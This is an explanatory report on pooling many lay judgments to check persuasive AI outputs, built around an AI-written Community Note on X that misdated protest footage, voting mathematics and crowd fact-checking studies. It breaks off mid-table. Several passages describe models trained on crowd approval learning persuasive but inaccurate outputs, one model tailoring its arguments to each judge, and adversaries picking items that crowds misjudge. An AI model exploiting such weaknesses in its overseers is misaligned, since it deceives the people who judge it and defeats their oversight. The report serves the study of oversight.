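# Pooling many lay judgments as a defense against persuasive AI outputs

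## What the proposal is and where crowds already judge AI

Pooling lay judgments is a proposed way of checking AI outputs. Many people without special expertise separately judge whether an AI's answer is accurate or helpful, and a fixed rule combines their judgments into one verdict. The hope is that this verdict will be right more often than the typical contributor, much as the average of many guesses at a length tends to be closer than a single guess. Pooling matters most when the AI's output is fluent, because a person reading alone easily mistakes fluency for accuracy.

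The proposal belongs to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) takes this definition from Samuel Bowman and colleagues. The general strategy, according to *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, is to reduce judgments that people cannot make reliably to easier ones that they can, for instance by giving the judge an AI assistant or by staging a debate between two AIs. The institute also wants researchers to test whether pooling several human raters' answers, weighted by each rater's confidence, would improve the training of AI models. Human judges matter because oversight of AI still "bottoms out in human judgement", as *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues,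 2026) puts it. Even a largely automated check depends at some point on a person's decision about what counts as a good answer.

### A false note and a hundred readers

On October 18, 2025, the American news channel MSNBC broadcast live aerial footage of a large crowd on Boston Common, at one of that day's "No Kings" protests against President Trump. A clip of it spread on the social network X, where users can write short notes that correct posts or add context. Other users' ratings decide which notes the public sees. An AI program taking part in this system, called Community Notes, proposed a note on the clip. The note dated the video to a 2017 protest in Boston, acknowledged that the real rally was large, and listed links to Wikipedia, Reuters and USA Today. Thompson (2025) reproduced its text in *Fact Check*, for the website Lead Stories.

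The note was wrong. Copeland, Ma and Malhotra reported for BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, that none of the note's three links supported its claim about the footage. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, found that four Boston-area television stations had shown similar views on the day of the rally.

Someone reading this note alone had little reason to doubt it. It was short and calm, conceded a point to the other side, and cited well-known sources. To catch the mistake, the reader would have had to open the links and notice that none of them dated the footage, search the web for earlier copies of the images, or know the Common well enough to see that the 2017 crowd had gathered in a different part of it. Few people do any of this for a post they are scrolling past. Senator Ted Cruz posted the same false claim, and *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (Columbia Journalism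 Review, 2025) reports that he based his post on screenshots of the note.

Suppose a hundred readers see the note and each votes, without talking to the others, on whether it is accurate. Forty get it wrong. One of them distrusts MSNBC, another thinks the trees look too green for October, and a third has confused this protest with another. The other sixty have noticed something wrong with the note or seen the rally on a local channel. The majority rejects the note, whereas a reader picked at random from the crowd would have had a forty percent chance of being fooled.

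But suppose instead that most of the hundred readers use the same shortcut of accepting any note with three links to well-known sources, and seventy vote that the note is accurate. The majority is wrong, and asking a thousand similar readers would yield about seven hundred wrong votes, which would only make the wrong verdict look better supported.

These numbers are invented, because no such vote took place. The note still had the status "Needs ratings" when the screenshots spread. Raters never approved it, but CJR found that most proposed notes on X go unrated, so the lack of approval doesn't show that raters recognized the note as false.

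Each of the hundred readers in the example is a lay judge, a person without special expertise in the question who says whether a claim or output is true, accurate or helpful. A heart surgeon, for instance, is a lay judge of aerial footage. The majority vote is an aggregation rule, a method that turns many judgments into one verdict. Other rules take the mean or median of numerical ratings. The mistake that seventy readers make is a shared error, one that many judges make on the same item in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it.

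Shared persuasion is influence by one AI model, or by several similar ones, that moves many judges toward the same answer. It improves the vote when a model argues well for a true claim, but it is dangerous when the answer is false. In the Boston case, Copeland and colleagues reported that Grok, the chatbot built into X, repeatedly gave users the false date, apparently taking it from the unapproved note. A careful reader who checked the note with Grok could have been given the note's own claim as confirmation. Grok later corrected its answer.

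### The argument for pooling, in four premises

The case for pooling as a defense against persuasive AI can be set out as follows.

1. Competence: on the items put to them, lay judges are right somewhat more often than chance.
2. Difference: their errors differ from judge to judge.
3. Cancellation: the aggregation rule cancels errors that differ.
4. Resistance: a persuasive model cannot push most judges the same wrong way on the same item.

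If all four hold, the pooled verdict will be more accurate than the typical judge, even about outputs that are fluent and false.

Competence and difference correspond to two assumptions of the Condorcet jury theorem, a classic result about majority voting. According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), the theorem assumes that voters are more likely to choose the right alternative than the wrong one, and that they act independently, uninfluenced by each other or anything outside. It also assumes that all voters are equally competent and choose between exactly two alternatives.

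When judges estimate a number, high guesses offset low ones. Errors can't offset each other this way on a true-or-false question, because there is only one way to be wrong, but wrong votes tend to remain a minority if different people err for unrelated reasons. In both cases, anyone who knows the pattern of errors can calculate the result a given pooling rule will produce.

Competence, difference and resistance are empirical conditions. Whether each one holds can vary between crowds, and between questions put to the same crowd. Any one of them can fail while the other two hold.

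How well a crowd judges depends heavily on the item. Another AI-written note on X stated that Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, and cited ABC News for a claim about events in September 2025. CJR reported that raters voted it down. Like the Boston note, it cited a source and was false, but anyone who followed the news at all could see the problem. Crowds do worse when the relevant knowledge is rare. If nobody in the crowd knows anything about the question, the votes are guesses, and pooling them doesn't produce knowledge. If two people in a hundred know the answer and the rest find the false one more plausible, the majority will outvote them.

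Lay judges can make the same errors even when nobody is trying to persuade them, because people share habits of thought. The readers who trusted any note with three links, for example, shared that habit without any campaign to influence them. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, warns that human evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors when people check models more capable than themselves. AISI lists limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the possible causes.

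Resistance is logically part of difference if "errors" means the errors people make after reading what the model wrote, because a model that pushes most judges the same way makes their errors alike. The two are still worth treating as separate premises because different evidence bears on them. An experiment in which a crowd rates ordinary news stories may show that its members err in different places, but it provides little evidence of what the same people will do when a capable model addresses all of them on one question. *Bridging Dependence* analyses a related situation, in which an "opinion leader" casts no vote but influences those who do, and notes that correlated errors can eliminate the majority's advantage or even reverse it.

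Resistance can also fail more easily than its wording suggests. Suppose sixty of a hundred judges would have voted correctly. If a model changes the minds of eleven of them, the count becomes forty-nine to fifty-one, so the majority is wrong even though the model persuaded only about one in nine judges. The premise therefore has to be read as a claim about how the judges finally vote, and the smaller the crowd's original majority, the fewer judges a model has to persuade to make it false.

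### Three ways an output comes to be convincing

A false answer can be persuasive by accident. In April 2026 Sam Illingworth asked Anthropic's model Claude to summarise a research paper he had co-written, and the summary said the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27 percent (Illingworth, 2026, *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*). The paper was a qualitative study of what people in community workshops expressed about environmental change through poems, and it did not deal with memory. Illingworth caught the invention only because the work was his own, and he thinks the precise figure helped make the sentence feel checked. In cases like this the model is not promoting a particular falsehood, and many of its errors will be clumsy enough for somebody to notice, but a crowd will have difficulty with the plausible ones.

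The situation changes when someone instructs a model to persuade. A fraudster or a political campaign could do this, and researchers do it in an experimental setting called consultancy. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes consultancy as a single AI trying to convince a judge who may ask it questions. There is no opponent, so the judge hears the case for only one answer. If the same model talks to a hundred judges, it argues for the same answer each time. It can also fit its replies to the person, for example by defending the date of a video to a judge who doubts the date and the source to a judge who doubts the source. This bears directly on the premise of difference, because a crowd whose members doubt a claim for many unrelated reasons is normally hard to win over with one argument, but a model in conversation can give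 each member a different one.

A model can also become persuasive without anyone telling it to mislead, if its developer trains it on the crowd's approval. A false answer that fools only a few judges loses the vote and gets no reward, while one that fools the majority gets the same reward as a true answer. Training therefore discourages the first kind and reinforces the second, so the false answers that remain are disproportionately ones on which the judges share an error. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, list this among the risks of their own proposal to train note-writing models on raters' feedback. A model optimised for helpfulness scores, they warn, could become very good at writing notes that are persuasive, seemingly neutral and inaccurate. Shi and colleagues describe the same worry more generally, as supervision that rewards behaviour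 that "looks good" without being good.

A crowd's record of catching accidental errors is some guide to how well it will catch more of them. It is a weaker guide to how the crowd will do against a model instructed to persuade. It may be hardly any guide to how the crowd will do against a model trained on the same crowd's votes, because that training rewards outputs the crowd wrongly approves.

### Fooled judges and fake judges

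So far, this report has assumed that the judges are real people making honest mistakes. Someone who wants a false verdict can also add fake judges by opening many accounts, by hand or with software, and voting from all of them. The four premises then no longer apply, because they describe real people and the aggregation rule is also counting fake accounts.

The two attacks call for different defenses. Against fake judges, Li and colleagues suggest using privacy-protecting methods to verify that each rating account belongs to a different person, limiting the influence of any single account, and detecting accounts that coordinate. These measures don't help against fooled judges, who are real people with one account each and sincerely believe what they vote for. A more skeptical public, in turn, would do little good if a few thousand automated accounts could outvote it.

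Some cases fall between the two. A person who pastes the question into a chatbot and submits its answer will pass any identity check, but has not been fooled in the ordinary sense, having barely considered the question. The vote still reflects the chatbot's judgment instead of the person's. If many voters do this with the same chatbot, a hundred ballots may carry little more information than one. It makes most sense to treat this as shared persuasion, because the cause is a common model and verifying the voters does not remove it.

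### Where lay crowds already judge AI outputs

Formal methods of scalable oversight are still largely experimental, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production. Lay crowds, however, already judge AI outputs in several places.

Crowds already judge AI outputs on Community Notes, where X lets developers enroll programs as "AI Note Writers" and human raters judge the programs' notes. According to the publication Indicator, eight of these AI contributors wrote about half of all the notes visible on the platform in the first three weeks of May 2026. Developers also use people's preferences among a model's outputs, including feedback from ordinary users, to train the model. Finally, some sites let visitors compare two chatbots' answers and vote, then rank the chatbots by the totals. *Search Arena*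 (2025) studies preferences of this sort for chatbots that search the web.

Raters on X mark a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can add a tag such as "Incorrect information". In training and in the rankings, people mostly indicate which output they prefer. None of these crowds is mainly asked whether an answer is true. The four-premise argument is about judges who try to tell true from false, so it applies to these crowds only to the extent that people find accurate answers more helpful than inaccurate ones, or prefer them.

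## When a majority beats its members and when it does worse

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, worked out the exact numerical consequences of the premises of competence and difference for majority voting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), his theorem shows that if voters are independent, equally competent and right more often than not, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows. Its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group's size increases without limit.

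### Counting votes

Individual accuracy, written p, is the probability that one judge gets a given true-or-false item right. Take three judges with p = 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is right in either case, so its accuracy is 0.648, already a little better than one judge's. For any odd number n of judges the same count gives

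P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing which k judges are the right ones. The results for two values of p are:

| Number of judges | Majority accuracy if p = 0.6 | Majority accuracy if p = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.16 |

The two columns move in opposite directions for the same reason. In a large crowd of independent judges, the share of correct votes is usually close to p. That share is very unlikely to fall below half if p is 0.6, and unlikely to rise above half if p is 0.45, in which case adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) states both results as a single theorem, which also says that adding judges changes nothing when p is 0.5.

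The majority verdict of a large group can be much more accurate than the group's members as long as p stays above one half. By the formula, about forty judges who are each right 60 percent of the time do as well as one expert who is right 90 percent of the time. Matching that expert takes about 160 judges at 55 percent accuracy and about 4,100 at 51 percent. But for very large groups, the theorem implies accuracy that is hard to believe. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that 100,000 voters with an accuracy of just 0.51 would reach the right majority verdict with probability 0.99999999987. Because no real electorate is close to infallible, they doubt the theorem's premises, especially independence.

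### Averaging numbers

Some crowds give ratings instead of votes, and for ratings it is easier to see exactly which errors survive pooling. Suppose judges estimate what percentage of the factual claims in an AI's answers are correct. One judge's error on one answer can be split into three parts:

- b, the common bias, which is the average error over all judges and all answers;
- s, the error that all judges share on this particular answer, which is sometimes positive and sometimes negative and averages zero over many answers;
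- u, the judge's own error, unrelated to anybody else's, which also averages zero.

The individual variance σ² is the variance of s + u, a measure of how widely a judge's errors scatter around the common bias. The error correlation ρ is the fraction of that variance that comes from s. When n judges' estimates are averaged, b and s come through whole, because every judge contributes the same amount of each. Only u shrinks, and its variance, (1 − ρ)σ², falls to (1 − ρ)σ²/n. The crowd's expected squared error is therefore b² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n, which rearranges to

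b² + (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As n grows, this approaches b² + ρσ². *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) derives the same variance term for panels of AI judges with no common bias. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) treats the more general case in which judges may differ in their averages, their spreads and their correlations with one another.

If the judges' errors have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and b is zero, a hundred judges with unrelated errors would typically miss by 2 points. If ρ is 0.1, they would miss by 6.6 points, and an infinitely large crowd would still miss by 6.3. With a common bias of 15 points as well, the hundred judges would miss by 16.4 points and the infinite crowd by 16.3, so adding more judges would barely reduce the error.

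The damage done by correlation can also be expressed as a loss of judges. The effective number of judges is how many independent ones would be as informative as the actual crowd:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.1, a hundred judges are worth about 9.2 independent ones and a thousand are worth about 9.9. The ceiling is 1/ρ, which is ten here. *RoPoLL* (2026), a study of AI judging panels, concludes that once a panel has about 1/ρ members, adding more helps almost not at all. The formula is closely related to the "design effect" that the statistician Leslie Kish described in 1965. It gives low counts for AI judges, too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine of them carried about 2.2 independent votes.

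### Two ways a shared influence does harm

A model that many judges listen to can raise ρ, and it can also move b. These are different kinds of damage.

Suppose the judges all consult one assistant that makes honest mistakes, overrating some answers and underrating others. Over many answers the mistakes even out, so b stays near zero. But on each answer the judges tend to err in the same direction, so s makes up more of their error and ρ rises. The effective number of judges falls, and the crowd becomes less reliable even though it has little overall bias.

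A model that always argues for a higher rating moves b, which does not appear in the formula for the effective number. A crowd can therefore have a high effective number of judges and still be badly wrong. If the persuasion also makes the judges agree more closely, σ² falls, and the crowd looks more trustworthy to anyone who goes by the spread of its answers. For example, if b moves from 0 to 20 points while the standard deviation falls from 20 to 10, the ratings are half as spread out but centered on a value that is off by 20 points.

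A steady bias can be corrected by giving the judges some answers whose true rating is known and subtracting their average error from later verdicts. This doesn't work on s, which changes from one answer to the next. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested small AI models on estimating quantities. Recalibrating the estimates on questions with known answers removed the overall bias but not the error specific to each question. They also show that taking a median or a trimmed mean instead of an ordinary mean cannot remove this error, because if every estimate on a question is too high by the same amount, so is the median.

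Subtracting a known bias also depends on the bias being the same on the test answers as on the others. If a model were honest on the test answers and misleading on a few others, the correction would be close to zero and wouldn't help judges with the misleading answers.

### A crowd that all reads the same thing

Condorcet's model treats judges as if each had a separate piece of evidence. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, examine the opposite case. For example, suppose the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, and the jurors can think of no explanation except that the person was there. Even in a jury of a thousand, everyone would see the same misleading clue.

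In their model, the truth gives rise to a body of evidence and influences the votes only through that evidence. For each body of evidence there is an ideal vote, which is the vote of an observer who interprets the evidence as well as possible but does not know the truth. Each juror matches the ideal vote with a probability above one half, and jurors misinterpret the evidence independently of one another. For example, one juror might take a defendant's smile as a sign of innocence while another takes it as a sign of guilt.

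Under these assumptions, Condorcet's reasoning applies to the ideal vote instead of the truth. Dietrich and List prove that as the jury grows, the probability that the majority matches the best interpretation of the evidence approaches one. The majority's chance of being right approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and adding jurors cannot raise it above that.

For example, suppose the evidence misleads even an ideal observer in 10 percent of cases, and each juror matches the ideal vote 60 percent of the time. One juror is then right with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. A jury of 101 matches the ideal vote about 98 percent of the time and is right about 88 percent of the time. An infinite jury is right 90 percent of the time. Adding 100 jurors to the first therefore raises accuracy by about 30 percentage points, but further jurors can add only about 2 more.

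A crowd reading one AI output is in much the same position as this jury. Everyone has the same sentences and citations, so the verdict can at best converge on what a very good reader would conclude from that text. Ten thousand people who read only the text of the false note about Boston Common would have had no more evidence than one person who read it.

The ceiling on the majority's accuracy rises if the judges gather their own evidence. Dietrich and List point out that courts usually forbid jurors to do this, but a crowd checking AI outputs doesn't need the same rule. Readers who each check the Boston note in a different way gain separate evidence about it. If they all ask the same chatbot, they again share a single body of evidence, slightly larger than before.

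There is a second way for such a crowd to fail, and I suspect—

though the model itself leaves the matter open—that it is the more common one. The theorem requires each juror to match the ideal vote more than half the time, whatever the evidence. Persuasive writing works against exactly this requirement. An answer may contain a contradiction that a careful reader would catch and most readers miss, and then the majority settles on the wrong interpretation of perfectly adequate evidence. More evidence would not help these judges much. They need more time, or someone to point at the contradiction.

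Shared evidence also changes how strongly a lopsided vote supports the majority's answer. If judges are independent and each is right with probability p, each additional vote of margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by p/(1 − p). *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the example of 14 advisers with p = 0.7. The majority is right about 94 percent of the time overall, but only about 85 percent of the time when the vote is eight to six. A unanimous vote would be overwhelming evidence if the judges were independent. When everyone has read the same text, though, near-unanimity mostly shows that the text clearly favors one answer. As Sasahara and colleagues note, a unanimously wrong panel looks the same to the user as a unanimously right one, and correlated errors make unanimously wrong panels more common.

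### Why average accuracy is not enough

A test of lay judges usually yields their average accuracy, such as 58 percent of items right, but that average does not determine how well a large crowd will do.

Suppose p is 0.7 on 70 percent of items and 0.3 on the remaining 30 percent. An individual's average accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A large crowd is almost always right on the easier items and almost always wrong on the harder ones, so it scores 70 percent. Eleven judges score about 67 percent. If p were 0.58 on every item, a large crowd would score nearly 100 percent.

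A majority can also do worse than its members. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine that half of all problems are easy, so each person has a 99 percent chance of being right, and half are difficult, so each person has a 49 percent chance. Individuals average 74 percent, but the majority of a very large crowd scores only 50 percent because it gets every easy problem right and every difficult one wrong.

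They conclude that a large crowd's accuracy is limited by the share of problems on which its members are more often right than wrong. Condorcet fixed p, the probability that a member is right, but their jury theorem lets it vary from problem to problem. It requires that values of p above one half be at least as common as the matching values below it, so 0.7 must be at least as common as 0.3. Larger crowds then do at least as well as smaller ones, but their accuracy converges on the share of easy problems, where p is above one half, plus half the share where p is exactly one half. On this view education matters much more than in Condorcet's model, because a crowd can raise this limit only by making difficult problems easy.

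All of these figures assume a fixed mixture of problems, but an adversary can choose which problems to submit. In the 70/30 example, someone who knows which items have p = 0.3 can submit only those. A randomly chosen judge would catch 30 percent of them, while a majority vote of eleven judges would catch about 8 percent and a majority vote of 101 would catch almost none. Against this adversary, pooling is worse than relying on a single judge because the majority usually outvotes the judges who are right.

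The adversary could find those items without understanding why they are hard, by trying many false claims on a similar crowd and keeping the ones it accepts. So the competence premise has to hold for the items the adversary would pick, and a good average on a random sample is weak evidence that it does.

### How many judges a persuader has to reach

Now let a persuader reach only part of the crowd. Judges whom it doesn't reach have accuracy p0 on the item, and judges whom it does reach have a lower accuracy, p1. If it reaches a share q, the crowd's average accuracy is

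(1 − q)p0 + q p1 = p0 − q(p0 − p1).

This average decides the outcome when the crowd is large and the judges err independently, even though they are no longer equally accurate. Grofman and colleagues stated the result, and Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, published a proof. If the average is above one half, the majority's accuracy approaches 1, and if it is below one half, it approaches 0. Setting the average equal to one half and solving for q gives the tipping point:

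q = (p0 − 0.5) / (p0 − p1).

If the persuader reaches more than this share of the judges, a majority vote in a large group fails. The formula applies when p0 is above one half and p1 is below it. If the judges the persuader reaches are still right more often than not, no share is large enough to make the vote fail.

| p0 (not reached) | p1 (reached) | Share at which a large majority tips |
|---|---|---|
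| 0.60 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 25% |
| 0.60 | 0 | 17% |
| 0.55 | 0.40 | 33% |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 75% |

Multiplying out the condition shows that the persuader wins when q(p0 − p1), the share of votes it turns from right to wrong, exceeds p0 − 0.5, the crowd's margin over one half. With p0 = 0.6, the margin is ten points, which either a weak persuader with a huge audience or a strong one with a small audience can overturn.

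In a crowd of ordinary size, the majority's accuracy falls gradually as a persuader reaches more judges. Consider 101 judges who each have an accuracy of 0.6, which drops to 0.4 if the persuader reaches them. If it reaches 60 percent of them, their average accuracy is 0.48 and the majority is right about one time in three, compared with 98 percent when nobody is reached. With a thousand judges, the majority is right about one time in ten. In very small groups, the majority can be right more than half the time even when the average accuracy is below 0.5. Grofman and colleagues give the example of three voters with accuracies of 0.72, 0.72 and 0, who average 0.48 but whose majority is right 52 percent of the time.

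How well a crowd resists persuasion depends on where the persuasion comes from. If it is in the output being judged, every judge reads it, so q is 1 and the crowd is safe only if p1 is above one half. If it comes from outside, such as from a chatbot that only some judges consult, q is below 1 and the judges who don't consult it give the crowd some protection.

### If independence is never exact

One objection is that the theorem assumes independent voters and real voters are never independent, so it can neither support pooling nor count against it. Even judges who never communicate share causes of error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists common evidence, common concepts and methods, and conditions such as noise or heat that impair everyone at once. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) adds advertising and promotional campaigns, which push many voters' decisions in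 the same direction. A secret ballot stops people from copying each other's votes, but it doesn't remove any of these shared influences.

Krishna Ladha's work on correlated votes answers much of the objection by showing that pooling can still help when votes are moderately dependent. Kanazawa (1998), in *A brief note on a further refinement of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, reports that Ladha proved in 1992 that a majority still does better than a single voter if the votes are not too correlated. A year later Ladha obtained a similar result for interchangeable voters, meaning that an observer has no reason to expect one voter to be right more often than another, or one group to be right together more often than another group of the same size.

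What does not survive is near-certainty. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, model each vote as the result of an underlying score, part of which all voters share. For p above one half and a correlation ρ between the scores, the error rate of an infinitely large majority is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. With p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.1, this comes to about 21 percent. The crowd is right 79 percent of the time, well above 60 and well short of 100.

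The amount of correlation a majority can tolerate depends on the source of that correlation. Grofman and colleagues consider voters with p = 0.6 who each follow an opinion leader with probability 0.2 and otherwise decide for themselves. The leader is also right 60 percent of the time. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the majority in a very large crowd is wrong too. When the leader is right, the majority is right. The crowd is therefore only as accurate as its leader, and pooling has no benefit.

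The correlation between votes in this example is only 0.04. *Bridging Dependence* shows that, when leader and voters are equally accurate, the correlation equals the square of the probability of following the leader, which is 0.2 here. By the formula for averages, the effective number of judges is then at most 25, and 25 independent voters with p = 0.6 would be right about 85 percent of the time. The effective number is thus a poor guide to majority votes when one source influences every voter. The same paper derives a safe limit on the probability of following the leader, which is one in six at p = 0.6. This matches the tipping point for p1 = 0, because a voter who follows a wrong leader is certain to be wrong.

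In the final case, the leader is wrong every time instead of only sometimes. Each voter's accuracy is now 0.48 on every item, and because it doesn't vary between items, the votes are uncorrelated. The majority of a large crowd is then almost always wrong. Ladha's results don't apply here, because they concern voters who are right more often than not. Testing this crowd for correlated errors would not reveal the problem, so someone would have to measure the judges' accuracy with the persuader at work.

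## Lay crowds compared with professional fact-checkers

Most measurements of how well lay crowds judge real material use news articles and treat professional fact-checkers' verdicts as the standard. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) report the most encouraging result in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*. Small groups of untrained people, rating articles from little more than the headline, came close to the judgments of professionals who had researched each article. A second team ran a similar comparison the same year and found that the crowd did much worse than the professionals.

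### Ratings from a headline

Facebook gave Allen and colleagues 796 articles that its algorithms had picked because they looked likely to be misleading, were spreading widely, or dealt with civic or health topics. The researchers dropped dead links and articles whose headline and first sentence made no factual claim, then randomly selected 207 of the rest. They recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked each to rate 20 articles.

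Half of these lay judges saw only each article's headline and opening sentence, and the other half also saw the publisher's web domain. They scored each article on seven scales, such as how true, reliable and unbiased it was, and the researchers averaged the seven scores. The median time per article was 23.5 seconds, so hardly anyone could have looked anything up. Three professional fact-checkers read all 207 articles in full and researched the central claim of each.

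The three fact-checkers often disagreed. They all put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or not sure) only 49 percent of the time, and each chose a different category 9 percent of the time. The average correlation between their accuracy scores was 0.62, where 0 means two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. For political articles, it was 0.56.

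Allen and colleagues then simulated crowds with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and correlated each crowd's average rating with the average of the three fact-checkers. When raters could see the publisher, a crowd of eight reached a correlation of 0.58 (margin of error 0.51 to 0.65). This was not significantly lower than the fact-checkers' correlation with each other, 0.62, but the margin of error was so wide that the crowd could have been noticeably worse without the test detecting it. With 22 or more raters, the correlation was at least 0.66, significantly higher than the correlation between fact-checkers. When raters could not see the publisher, a crowd needed 12 people to reach 0.57.

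Choosing better raters made little difference. People who knew more about politics, or who scored higher on a test of analytical thinking, agreed more with the fact-checkers. But a crowd of 26 drawn only from the higher-scoring half was not significantly better than a mixed crowd, although crowds from that half needed only about half as many people to reach the same level of agreement. The formula for averages predicts this result when the weaker raters' extra errors are mostly not shared with other raters.

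### What an AUC of 0.86 means

A platform can't decide which articles to label from a correlation alone, so Allen and colleagues also tested how well the crowd's average rating separated articles that most of the fact-checkers had called true from all the others. They measured this with the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the crowd rated a randomly chosen article from the true group higher than a randomly chosen article from the rest. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

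With the publisher shown, a crowd of 26 reached an AUC of 0.86, and larger crowds did hardly any better. The AUC levelled off at 0.90 to 0.92 on the 102 articles where the fact-checkers were unanimous, but at only 0.74 to 0.78 on the 105 where they disagreed.

Classifying articles as true or false requires a cutoff, a rating above which an article counts as true. The researchers chose the cutoff that worked best on articles whose answers they already had, then tested it on other articles. In that test, the crowd of 26 agreed with the professional majority 83 percent of the time when the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74 percent when they were not. The AUC of 0.86 is a different measure and does not mean that the crowd classified 86 percent of articles correctly.

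The correlation and the AUC also miss the common bias, b in the previous section's formula, and this limitation matters a good deal for persuasive AI. If every rater scored every article one point too high, neither measure would change, because the order of the articles and the distances between them would stay the same. A crowd that had become uniformly too trusting could still produce an AUC of 0.86, and the change would show only in the cutoff.

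### A crowd that fell short

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, tested a crowd under conditions closer to breaking news. Each day they took the most popular new articles from low-quality sources: one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one without a clear slant. Ordinary Americans and professional fact-checkers judged them within 72 hours of publication. The study collected 12,883 lay evaluations of 135 articles.

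In *A Modest Ox*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, the New York University researchers compared their results with those of Allen and colleagues. They counted a verdict as correct if it matched the fact-checkers' most common answer. With simple rules, such as taking the crowd's most common answer, ordinary crowds were correct less than 63 percent of the time. Crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64 percent. The professional benchmark was higher, with one fact-checker agreeing with the most common answer of the others 72.8 percent of the time.

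Several differences between the studies could explain the gap, and the New York group emphasizes the choice of articles. Facebook's selection mixed mainstream and low-quality publishers, so a crowd could do fairly well just by trusting reputable-looking stories more than others. This shortcut helps little when all the articles come from dubious sites and some of them are true. The group mentions its own unpublished work, in which ordinary people judged mainstream news much more accurately than news from low-quality sources.

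The studies also differed in timing. Many of the articles Allen and colleagues used were months or years old, so the facts were well established and some raters may already have heard them. Godel's raters judged stories that fact-checking organizations often had not yet checked, which is the more relevant case for a system meant to stop a false claim while it is spreading.

The aggregation rule matters too, because taking the most common answer discards information that the mean keeps. If six of ten raters give an article 5 out of 7 for accuracy and the other four give it 1, most raters lean toward "true", but the mean is 3.4, which is on the "false" side of the midpoint. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) compared such rules on statements about COVID-19 that PolitiFact had already rated. The mean of the crowd's judgments agreed best with PolitiFact, followed by the median and then the majority vote.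 Godel and colleagues also tried machine-learning methods that took the crowd's responses as inputs. Most did no better than the simple rules, but two reached 68 percent, against a benchmark of 69.4 percent for the articles concerned. Those two results call for some caution because they were the best of a larger set of attempts.

### Which benchmark is fair

The two studies' benchmarks explain part of their disagreement. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) pointed out that Allen and colleagues scored the crowd against the mean of three fact-checkers, but each fact-checker against just one other. A mean of three is easier to match because some of the individual errors cancel out.

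If the three fact-checkers' scores are about equally spread out, any crowd's correlation with their mean is higher than its average correlation with one of them by a factor of √(3/(1 + 2 × 0.62)), or about 1.16. Dividing the crowd's 0.66 by this factor gives about 0.57, which is below the professionals' 0.62 correlation with one another. An appendix to the original paper contains the direct comparison, and Resnick and colleagues report that it also shows the crowd doing slightly worse than a single fact-checker.

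The New York result is also less certain than it looks. Resnick and colleagues calculate that with 135 articles, a measured accuracy of around 65 percent has a margin of error of 8 points either way. A crowd and a professional of equal ability could easily have come out 7 points apart. The two studies may not conflict much, since one found a crowd a little below a single professional and the other found a crowd that was probably below one by an uncertain amount.

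*Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale*, a review article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, is more optimistic. It reports strong correlations between the judgments of crowds and fact-checkers across different study designs, sets of items and groups of participants. This makes it unlikely that Allen and colleagues got their result only because of the articles they happened to use. But a strong correlation doesn't establish how many articles a crowd would label correctly at a given cutoff.

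### When raters look for evidence

Resnick and colleagues then had new raters judge articles from both studies. Four experienced journalists rated the same articles, and the researchers scored each lay or professional panel by how closely its ratings correlated with those of one journalist outside the panel. One journalist's ratings correlated with another's at 0.65, and the mean rating of three journalists correlated with a fourth's at 0.73.

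Lay raters worked under one of three conditions. One group only opened and read the article. A second group also had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found. A third group did not search but reviewed up to four of the searchers' links, chosen so that liberals, moderates and conservatives each had a favorite among them. Every article received 54 ratings in each condition.

| Task before rating | One rater's correlation with a journalist | Agreement between raters | Raters needed to match 1 journalist | To match 2 | To match 3 |
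|---|---|---|---|---|---|
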